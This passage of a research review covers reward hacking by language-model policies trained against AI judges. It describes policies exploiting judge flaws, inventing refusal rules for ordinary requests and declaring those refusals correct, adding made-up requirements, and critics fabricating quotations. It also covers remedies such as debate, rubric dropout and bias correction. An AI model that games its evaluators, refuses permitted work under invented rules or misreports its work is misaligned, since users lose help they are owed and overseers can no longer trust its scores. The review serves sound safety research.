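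They then planted the patterns in a policy with 1.5 billion parameters by using SFT to train it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared once at each share. To measure the starting rates, they sampled 4,000 answers from each version on each set of problems. They also recorded the exposure of every pattern before GRPO began.

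The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps each. Four judges each trained all three versions once on easy problems and once on hard ones, for 24 runs. Three other judges each trained the three versions on hard problems only, for nine more, and the last three runs used a policy without planted patterns. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the share of wrong but accepted answers showing it rose by at least five percentage points on separate test problems and was still that high at the next check.

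Policies exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. The first pattern they exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in six, and the highest starting rate in two. In five of the 12, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest starting rate.

The false-positive rate did better at the easier task of separating patterns that were eventually exploited from those that never were. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure ranked a random exploited pattern above a random unexploited one 97% of the time, and the false-positive rate did so 94% of the time. The judge's overall accuracy did not help separate the two groups.

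The result also fits the puzzle from Huang and colleagues' experiment. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge accepted a lone symbol as an answer on 63% of the problems, compared with 13% for the original judge. On hard problems, Lyu and colleagues' policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in one.

### Predictions made in advance

The 12 successes are less independent than they look, because the runs started from only three versions of the policy. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained six more versions, each with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the SFT examples. They chose each pair so that exposure pointed to one pattern, while either the false-positive rate or the starting rate pointed to the other. There were two runs for each pair, and these are the results of the first:

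| Pair | Pattern | Starting rate | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Appeal to authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| 1 | Unsupported claim of correctness | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| 2 | Lone symbol | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| 2 | Opening words only | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
| 3 | Unsupported claim of correctness | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
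| 3 | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

Exposure also roughly predicts when the first exploited pattern will take off. In the main runs, the number of steps this took was about 280 divided by the pattern's exposure, so a pattern with an exposure of 4 would take about 70 steps. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in those runs, so it might be that neither pattern in the example with 256 answers would have taken off within 300 steps. In all six later runs, the takeoff fell within the predicted range, but the ranges were wide. For the first run in the table, the prediction was step 82, with a range from 44 to 153.

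In four other runs, the researchers simulated a repair by adding a rule that rejected one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, and the policy then exploited a different pattern. A developer who fixes one flaw may therefore gain little time.

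Exposure predicts only which pattern takes off first. In three of the four runs with the first two pairs, the other pattern took off later and had replaced the winner by step 300. Once the winner fills most of a group, the group's average reward approaches the winner's acceptance rate. Another pattern can then earn an above-average reward only if the judge accepts it more often and the policy still produces it. In the first run in the table, the policy had stopped producing the other pattern, so the winner stayed in place. The starting rate therefore matters most early in training, and the false-positive rate matters more later.

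### Why exploitation happened only on hard problems

The untrained policy had solved the hard problems in one or two of eight attempts and the easy ones in five to seven. In seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse happened in none of the pairs.

GRPO's group comparison helps to explain this. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers to a problem, each accepted answer has an advantage of

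√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) ).

If the only accepted answer is an exploit, the fraction of answers accepted, q, is 1/8 and the exploit's advantage is 2.47. If the judge also accepts five correct answers, q is 6/8 and the exploit's advantage is only 0.54. At the acceptance rates in the actual runs, an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones, although the judges accepted the patterns equally often on both.

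Rejected exploits also count. Averaged over accepted and rejected cases, a pattern's advantage is proportional to

(FPR − q) / √( q(1 − q) ),

so it is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than the policy's average answer. Take a pattern with a false-positive rate of 60%. On hard problems, where the judges that could be fooled initially accepted about 21% of answers, training reinforces it. On easy problems, where they accepted about 64%, training slightly discourages it. This also explains the one wrong prediction in the runs with a simulated repair. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time but the average answer 26% of the time, so the pattern had almost no advantage.

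The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of two collections, so difficulty may not explain the whole result. But studies of programming tasks found similar results. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found less reward hacking on easier problems, even when training time was doubled to 800 steps. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) analysed 325 runs in which policies could cheat on programming problems, and found that cheating took over sooner when the easy problems came first than with many other orders. They suggest this happens because the hard problems are left together at the end, where correct answers are too rare to compete with cheating.

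Easy tasks offer no such protection when the judge adds a bonus to the score for the task. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), an AI company rewarded a 1-billion-parameter policy partly for following writing instructions and partly for using the word "silver", which the prompt never mentioned. The time until half the answers contained the word depended on the instructions:

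| Task score | Steps until half the answers said "silver" |
|---|---|
| Stuck near zero | 38 |
| At the maximum from the start | 47 |
| Rising gradually from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

When every answer has full marks for the task, only the bonus for "silver" separates their scores. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, an exploit replaced a correct answer and could never score higher than a correct answer would. A preference for length or formatting is more like the bonus for "silver", because a correct answer can receive it too, so developers should not expect easy prompts to prevent drift toward longer or more heavily formatted answers.

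### Patterns that a policy rarely produces

The main limit of Lyu and colleagues' experiment is that they had to plant the patterns. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original policy showed any of them. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, they would have yielded less than 0.03 rewards per step, about one-seventieth of the lowest exposure of any pattern that a policy exploited first. The three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiment therefore shows that exposure determines which available pattern a policy exploits first, but not that this policy would have found any of them by itself.

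Other policies have found such patterns without help, including those of Huang and colleagues, who planted nothing in theirs. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which five of ten runs against one judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. But exploitation can be hard to produce. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, but found it harder than expected to get reinforcement learning to produce cheating.

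Developers may also plant patterns by accident when they train a policy on another model's answers. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used number puzzles in which a policy could pass by changing the test instead of solving the puzzle. Gupta and Joshi report that after SFT on data in which 1.2% of examples contained cheating, two of six policies began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The 1.2% share is smaller than in any of Lyu and colleagues' runs.

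A low starting rate may only delay exploitation. Prime Intellect also had its policy write stories about an ancient forest, and in each run rewarded a different word:

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

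"Tuesday" appeared in 47.7% of the stories by step 100, and its share was still rising. The lowest starting rates are imprecise because they correspond to one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories. With 128 stories per step, "copper" would have earned about 0.4 rewards per step at first, far below the 1.92 needed in Lyu and colleagues' main runs. But Prime Intellect used a learning rate 100 times as high and a different kind of reward, so the threshold from those runs doesn't apply here.

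Deng and colleagues also found that policies that cheated more often at first did not always get to cheating in half their answers sooner. The learning rate, the order of the problems, the number of answers sampled per problem and chance also affected the timing.

Calculating exposure also requires measuring the starting rate. For common patterns this takes little compute, and Lyu and colleagues' 4,000 samples were only about 5% of the answers in one training run. A pattern that never appears in those samples probably has an exposure below 0.2. Rarer patterns need another method, such as the one in EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, which fine-tunes a copy of the policy on exploits and uses the copy's reasoning to prompt the original into producing them. Correcting for this prompting gives an estimate of how often the original would produce the exploits by itself, but early in training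 the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude. Both methods miss patterns that nobody thought to look for.

### How soon policies found planted biases

CHERRL is Wang and colleagues' environment for planting biases. The judge scores an answer from 0 to 1, and the bonus for the chosen feature is 0.5. They tested bonuses for particular words, good wishes, self-praise and a fixed format on both medical and instruction-following prompts, which gives eight settings. They did not plant the features in the policy beforehand.

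The policy exploited the bonus in six settings. Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the bonus had clearly raised the average score and the feature had also become common among the highest-scoring answers. To explain the differences in timing, they calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. It divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, so a value below 1 means that the feature went with failure:

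| Rewarded feature | Prompts | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good wishes | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instruction-following | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format | Instruction-following | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instruction-following | 0.53 | 478 |

Policies generally took longer to exploit features that were less strongly associated with success. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature found in good answers becomes more common as the policy learns to write good answers, while the reward for a feature found in bad answers has to outweigh the loss in quality.

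Six runs is a small sample, and the pattern is less stable than it appears in the table. When the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 in two of the settings, the fixed format had a higher odds ratio than the particular words on medical prompts, but the policy still began exploiting it much later. With a bonus of 1.0, the fixed format had an odds ratio of 0.95 and exploitation began at step 262, compared with 0.87 and step 70 for the particular words. In both settings, a larger bonus made exploitation start sooner, as expected.

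The starting rate may explain some of these differences. Wang and colleagues suspect it explains the lack of exploitation in two settings, good wishes on instruction-following prompts and the fixed format on medical prompts. They did not report how often each feature appeared at the start, so nobody can calculate its exposure and compare the two explanations.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* measured both factors. Its grader accepted any answer that contained a chosen three-token phrase, and the paper repeated the training with about 60 phrases that had appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained policy's answers. Frequent phrases that went with wrong answers tended to make the policy collapse, while frequent phrases that went with right answers usually left its performance mediocre. Rarer phrases could still spread if they went with right answers, but tended to disappear if they went with wrong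 ones.

This last result counts against exposure as a general predictor. One phrase that disappeared had appeared in 5.9% of answers, and the grader always accepted it. With 256 answers per step, it would have earned about 15 rewards per step at first, far more than the patterns in Lyu and colleagues' later runs. One possible reason for the difference is that their patterns made up the whole answer, so each reward reinforced only the pattern. A three-token phrase is a small part of a long solution, and a reward reinforces the rest of the solution too. Exposure may therefore predict best when the exploit makes up nearly all of the answer.

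Despite these differences, all of this evidence suggests that a policy is more likely to exploit a flaw if it already produces the relevant pattern and if answers with the pattern receive more reward than its other answers. Lyu and colleagues measured this reward advantage by comparing a pattern's false-positive rate with the average acceptance rate. In CHERRL, the advantage is the bonus plus any difference in quality between answers with and without the feature.

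### Length and other features that are present from the start

A simple calculation shows what this means for a preference for length. Suppose that a share p of answers has some feature, and that these answers earn Δ more reward on average than the others. Their reward is then (1 − p)Δ above the overall average. Since they make up a share p of the answers, the total push towards the feature is proportional to

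p(1 − p)Δ.

A policy's answers always vary in length. If the feature is being longer than the median, p is one half from the start. A judge that gives these answers just 0.05 more produces a push of 0.0125. If 1% of answers contain self-praise and it earns a bonus of 0.5, the push is only about 0.005. The length bias is a tenth as large but has about 2.5 times the effect at first. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which this calculation leaves out.)

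A policy's answers already vary in length, so they should start to drift in length almost immediately, and how fast depends on the size of the judge's bias. The same applies to bullet points and bold text on prompts where the policy already uses them in some of its answers. Self-praise should appear later, although developers have reported it with judges whose biases nobody planted. A short trial run could therefore reveal a length bias but miss self-praise, which took more than 450 steps to appear in CHERRL.

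A judge that prefers one particular length should be harder to exploit than one that simply prefers longer answers, because almost any increase in length earns more from the latter. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* also tested graders that accepted wrong answers only if their length fell within a certain range. In most runs, the policy learned to hit the range only some of the time, and training was just slower. The policy exploited the grader most when the range was close to the length its answers reached under a correct grader.

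Neither Lyu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested a preference for length, so the predicted order remains untested. Researchers could test it in CHERRL by giving one judge a small bonus for length and a large one for self-praise. If the prediction is right, the policy's answers should become longer well before they start to praise themselves.

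## Do stronger judges, several judges or bias corrections stop the drift?

A developer who knows a judge is flawed can use a better judge, combine several, correct the known biases or change how the judge reaches its verdict. Researchers have trained policies with all of these remedies, but many only delayed the exploitation. One appeared to work because the policy had learned to fool the evaluator as well as the judge.

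### More accurate judges

Wang trained the policy with 0.5 billion parameters under seven judges from three model families. Before training, he measured each judge's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. He then calculated how deeply the policy had fooled the judge,

(FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀),

where FPR₀ is the judge's false-positive rate at the start. The result is 0 if the rate has not changed and 1 if the judge now accepts every wrong answer. The policy initially solved 33% of the test problems.

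| Judge | AUC before training | Depth of hacking, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 9% |

More accurate judges were generally harder to fool. Across the 12 combinations of policy and judge, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The most accurate judge prevented the loss of accuracy, but its false-positive rate still rose from 16% to 47%. Judge size predicted depth less well, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had depths between 0.37 and 0.85.

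The gap in ability between judge and policy may matter more than the judge's own accuracy. Wang tested this with two pairs of judge-policy combinations chosen in advance. In one pair, the 3-billion-parameter judge was further ahead of the smaller policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge was of the larger one. If a wider gap protected the judge, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have taken at least as long to fool, but its policy fooled it about 3.5 times sooner. The other pair gave a similar result, but 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

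These judges answered yes or no without reasoning first, and Wang had not fine-tuned them. Huang and colleagues' experiment showed that a fine-tuned judge can be more accurate and still easier to fool.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether reasoning makes a judge safer to train against. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general chat prompts from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others learned to reason before scoring, first by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning and then through further training with GRPO. The researchers used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

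Judges without reasoning failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most policies eventually got almost full marks from their own judge while their gold scores collapsed. A larger judge generally delayed the collapse and led to a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising. The judges' agreement with the gold judge before training did not predict this difference:

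| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge (100 is perfect) | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |

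Judges trained on shorter reasoning, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982, led to weaker policies on average, and exploitation was worst with the 43-token reasoning.

Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the apparent success was another form of reward hacking. In all of the more than 100 examples they inspected, the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge refused ordinary requests under rules it had made up, then added text declaring the refusal correct. The gold scores had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which suggests that the policies needed time to find such a strategy.

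The same Llama policy also scored 89.6% in creative writing on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with another model's. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2% and OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the policy scored only 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It added made-up requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as if the user had set them. The other two policies trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge did not do as well on the benchmark.

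Copying the gold judge's reasoning may have given the small judges its weaknesses as well as its standards. A policy that learned to fool a small judge could then fool the gold judge too. This would explain why policies trained with the judge that learned to reason solely through reinforcement learning fooled only that judge. But GPT-4.1 was also fooled, although it supplied no text for the judges' training, so different judges must share some of the weakness. The researchers also rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times to add rules against this specific pattern, and it still gave the answers high scores.

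### Several judges

If judges make different mistakes, it should be harder for a policy to fool all of them. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou tested this on errors produced by self-play, in which a model learns from its own verdicts. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved school mathematics problems and judged its solutions without an answer key. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the solutions it had accepted to those it had rejected. The share of its own solutions that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the answer key to choose the training pairs instead, the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed.

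Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by telling the model to answer without reasoning, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. The gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy can be no larger than the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason and initially solved 84% of a related set of problems, the gap after self-play was only 9 percentage points.

The new errors also fooled judges that had taken no part in the training:

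| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the policy's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| First three judges, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

The last row comes from the run with the smallest effect, and the average over three runs was 65%. Requiring all three judges to agree blocked many errors, but fewer than if the judges had made their mistakes independently. In the run shown, all three accepted 581 of the wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their mistakes were independent.

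Zhou then used the three judges' unanimous approval as the training reward. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3 14B, a judge not used in training, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. Accuracy did not change. The policy had learned to write errors that many judges accept. For a similar reason, Yue and Vance's five-judge vote still taught policies to refuse questions about former capitals.

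Ensembles have done better in rubric-based training. A paper from the University of California, Berkeley, called *Judging the Judges* like Soumik's, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical questions with a fixed rubric and different judges. It then scored the policies on HealthBench:

| Judge used for training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
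| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Average of Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.307 |
| Average of Gemini and DeepSeek, large disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence, large disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

Simply averaging the two judges' scores did worse than using the better judge alone. The best method, RaRE, uses the probability that each judge assigns to every score from 1 to 5, and gives less weight to a judge that spreads its probability widely. If the judges' ratings are far enough apart, RaRE replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the rest of its group, so that the answer has no effect on the GRPO update.

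The gain may be smaller than it looks. The researchers chose the disagreement threshold using 1,000 of the HealthBench prompts, and the score was sensitive to it. For the Gemini and DeepSeek pair, raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.35 lowered the score on those prompts from 0.330 to 0.273, below the 0.314 without any threshold. GPT-4o mini was both a training judge and the evaluator, although RaRE still came first when a model from another company regraded the answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with an answer key, RaRE (0.412) did not differ significantly from the best single judge (0.406).

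The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measured different things. RaRE improved the average quality of a policy's answers, but the researchers did not test whether the policy learned to exploit flaws that the judges share. Dropping disagreements can't remove such flaws, because judges that make the same mistake agree. The researchers acknowledge that it can also discard a correct warning when only one judge notices an unsafe answer.

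### Having the judge answer first

Asking a judge to check more carefully did little to stop it from accepting wrong answers from self-play. When Zhou told the Qwen3 4B judge to recompute the solution and reject it if uncertain, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When the judge instead had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted 1.2%, even though the policy's solution was visible throughout.

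A judge that accepts only answers matching its own can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. The judge solved 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at about 7%. When it was instructed to recompute, its false-positive rate was ten times that limit, so it can't have been solving the problems independently.

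Zhou also repeated the self-play with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's solution. In three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the exploitation, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics hardly changed.

The test favoured this method because the judge could reason and the policy could not. The judge's own answers served as the answer key and were 93% correct; a weaker judge's would be less accurate. On programming problems, Zhou had judges choose among 16 programs and measured how far the judges' acceptance rate for the chosen programs exceeded the programs' true pass rate. Having the judge answer first reduced this gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 for one with 1.7 billion. The method also needs answers that can be matched exactly, so it doesn't yet apply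 to essays or medical advice.

### Correcting one bias at a time

The simplest remedy for a known bias is to correct for it. Judging each pair of answers in both orders corrects for position bias, but length and style biases are harder to correct because the model being trained can change something else about its answers in response.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward model's score:

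corrected reward = reward − λ · (number of tokens)/100.

They ran four training runs for each of three values of λ. At the strongest setting, λ = 8, the policy's answers became shorter, but other qualities changed too:

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the policy stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
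| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

Without the penalty, training left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who tested only those would miss the change.

Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. Their explanation is that a policy that can no longer gain reward from length exploits a related feature, here confidence, because reward models tend to penalize hedging. A simpler explanation is that hedges and explanations take up words, so any pressure to be brief could remove them, even if the reward model gave no extra reward for confidence. A training run that rewarded only brevity would help separate the two.

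A length penalty doesn't always do visible harm. *Judging the Judges*, a Berkeley study, found that training with GPT-4o mini as the judge raised average length from 1,610 to 3,869 characters on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. A penalty kept it to 1,815, and the score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314. But the study did not report whether the policy had become more confident. The choice of judge also clearly affected length. With the same rubric and algorithm, the average ranged from 3,016 characters under Gemini to 4,742 under gpt-oss-120b.

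Other corrections remove the effect of length from the reward model's scores after training. Lamparth and colleagues retested one that fits a curve to the relationship between length and reward and subtracts it. Across all AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four modern reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so the correlation across prompts is the wrong one to correct.

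### Correcting inside the reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, corrected the reward model's internal activity instead of its scores. To find a direction that represents length, they averaged the model's activity on long correct answers and subtracted its average on short correct ones. If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the model's activity on a new answer, the corrected activity is

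h − (p · h)p.

This removes whatever part of h lies along p before the model computes the reward.

The method reduced biases for length, position and confident wording in five reward models. The confidence bias was large, with "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer lowering the models' accuracy at choosing it by an average of 22.6%. The method did not work well for sycophancy or for preferences for particular models' writing styles, neither of which a single direction seems able to capture.

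Fein and colleagues also found that earlier attempts to remove length bias had gone too far. An older reward model preferred long answers. The developers of several newer models had selected training data to prevent this, and those models penalized long answers. They more often preferred a short wrong solution to a mathematics problem when the correct one was long. A policy trained with such a model should drift towards short answers.

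The effect of these corrections on policies is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues tested the method by having each corrected reward model choose the best of several sampled answers, and results improved for four of the five reward models. This tests the correction much less severely than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning would. Contextual calibration, which reduced a judge's favouritism towards GPT-4 and related models, has also not yet been shown to change what a policy learns.

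### Changing the rubric at every step

A fixed rubric gives the policy a fixed set of weaknesses to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. GPT-4o mini, the training judge, scored all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers on separate benchmarks as the gold judge.

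These are the results for policies with 8 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Criteria left out | Highest gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| ResearchQA | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| ResearchQA | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

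Dropout reduced the late losses without raising the peaks much. On ResearchQA, the gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600 with half the criteria left out, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Policies trained with and without dropout did about equally well on the full training rubric, so dropout hadn't simply slowed all learning. At 1.7 billion parameters, leaving out half the criteria brought no gain on HealthBench-Hard.

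A mathematical result from Yang and colleagues may explain why the decline continues. They show that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout changes only the scale of an answer's expected advantage, so a shortcut that satisfies one criterion still earns extra reward on average. Dropout makes that reward less consistent, especially for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion, but it doesn't change how the judge applies the remaining criteria. Answers that exploit an error the judge makes on all of them therefore gain as much as before.

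Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens the method further. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are missing only 25% of the time. Block Dropout groups similar criteria and leaves them out together, so the requirement is missing 50% of the time. This improved the gold scores further at the same dropout rate.

### Debate during training

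A more ambitious remedy trains an opponent to look for errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained one model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, in two roles. The solver wrote a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and the critic argued that the solution was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model that did not change during training, read both and decided whether the final answer was correct. It judged each exchange eight times, and each role's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour.

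In the comparison run, the judge saw only the solution. Another run used the answer key as the reward. These were the highest accuracies on held-out problems:

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between the judge and the answer key. Without a critic, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward rose, and the judge's verdicts became less related to the truth. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the verdicts remained about as reliable as before. This stability is more useful than a slightly higher peak to developers without an answer key, because they can't tell when to stop training.

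The critic also changed how the solver wrote. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Solvers trained with a critic did not insert these comments late in training, although they still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

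Part of the stability may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Differences between the runs at the same step therefore partly reflect different amounts of training. By Gao and colleagues' law, a policy that has moved less from its starting point should also have lost less quality.

Debate also gives the critic a reason to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections, won almost every exchange through the judge's verbosity bias, and made the solver's accuracy collapse. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Some critics were instructed to confirm correct solutions but learned from the reward to object anyway. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton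 accept some of this behaviour because only the solver's first answer matters after training, but they worry that the word limit could stop the critic from explaining a subtle error.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, one critique was no longer enough to keep it reliable. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the normal judge's level. But the solver used capital letters and accusations in its replies, and the critic invented quotations.

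Other changes to the procedure failed. Showing the judge two solutions to compare sped up the exploitation, and using a critic that did not learn alongside the solver worked no better than using none. Kenton and colleagues describe a separate experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate raised accuracy but the critic increasingly misled the judge. Debate therefore depends on balancing the solver and the critic, and so far its benefits are clearest in mathematics, where researchers can detect failures with an answer key.

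### Prevention, delay and concealment

Testing the judge or reward model before training can't show which of these outcomes a remedy will have. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with four cases that share the same reward model, correction and test data, and differ only in the starting policy. Every score computed from the test data is the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows each answer's true quality. After training, one policy improves cleanly, one improves but picks up another bias, one exchanges the first bias for another without improving, and one gets worse.

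They also reviewed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported enough to prove a clean success. They recommend applying the corrected reward to at least two different policies, then measuring true quality and changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. Even these tests cover only the features the researchers chose to measure.

In the experiments on policies, some remedies worked better than others. Having a capable judge answer the question itself before grading removes the reward for most of the convincing errors, so it can prevent the drift on tasks with one checkable answer. A length penalty reverses the drift in length but can make other qualities worse. Debate stopped the decline in accuracy throughout the main experiment, which is stronger evidence than a delay but doesn't rule out a later decline. Rubric dropout and larger judges that don't reason only delayed the loss,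 since gold scores still fell.

With the reasoning judges, the problem stayed hidden because the gold judge was vulnerable to the same answers. Ensembles carry the same risk when the evaluator shares their blind spots, as Qwen3 14B did in Zhou's experiment. The answer key exposed the failure there, but Liu and colleagues had no answer key for open-ended requests and discovered the invented rules only by reading the policy's answers.

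## How does this compare with the exploitation of human raters?

Developers trained language models on human ratings before AI judges were good enough to replace the raters. Some of those models also learned to exploit weaknesses in the ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, raises the questions of how closely AI feedback matches human judgement and how its bias affects later training. People and AI judges share some biases but not others. If they had the same biases, experiments with judges would be a cheap way to learn what human feedback does to a policy. Very few studies have trained policies on both kinds of feedback.

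### Measuring people and judges

*Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) estimated six biases in both human raters and AI judges. It gave each language model a chess-style rating, which predicts how often the model wins, and added terms for features of its answers. The human votes came from Chatbot Arena and the AI judges' verdicts from WildBench, another set of user questions. The table shows how many rating points each feature was worth in an average comparison. For scale, 50 points separated the best model on Chatbot Arena from the tenth best.

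| Feature of the answer | People | Judges |
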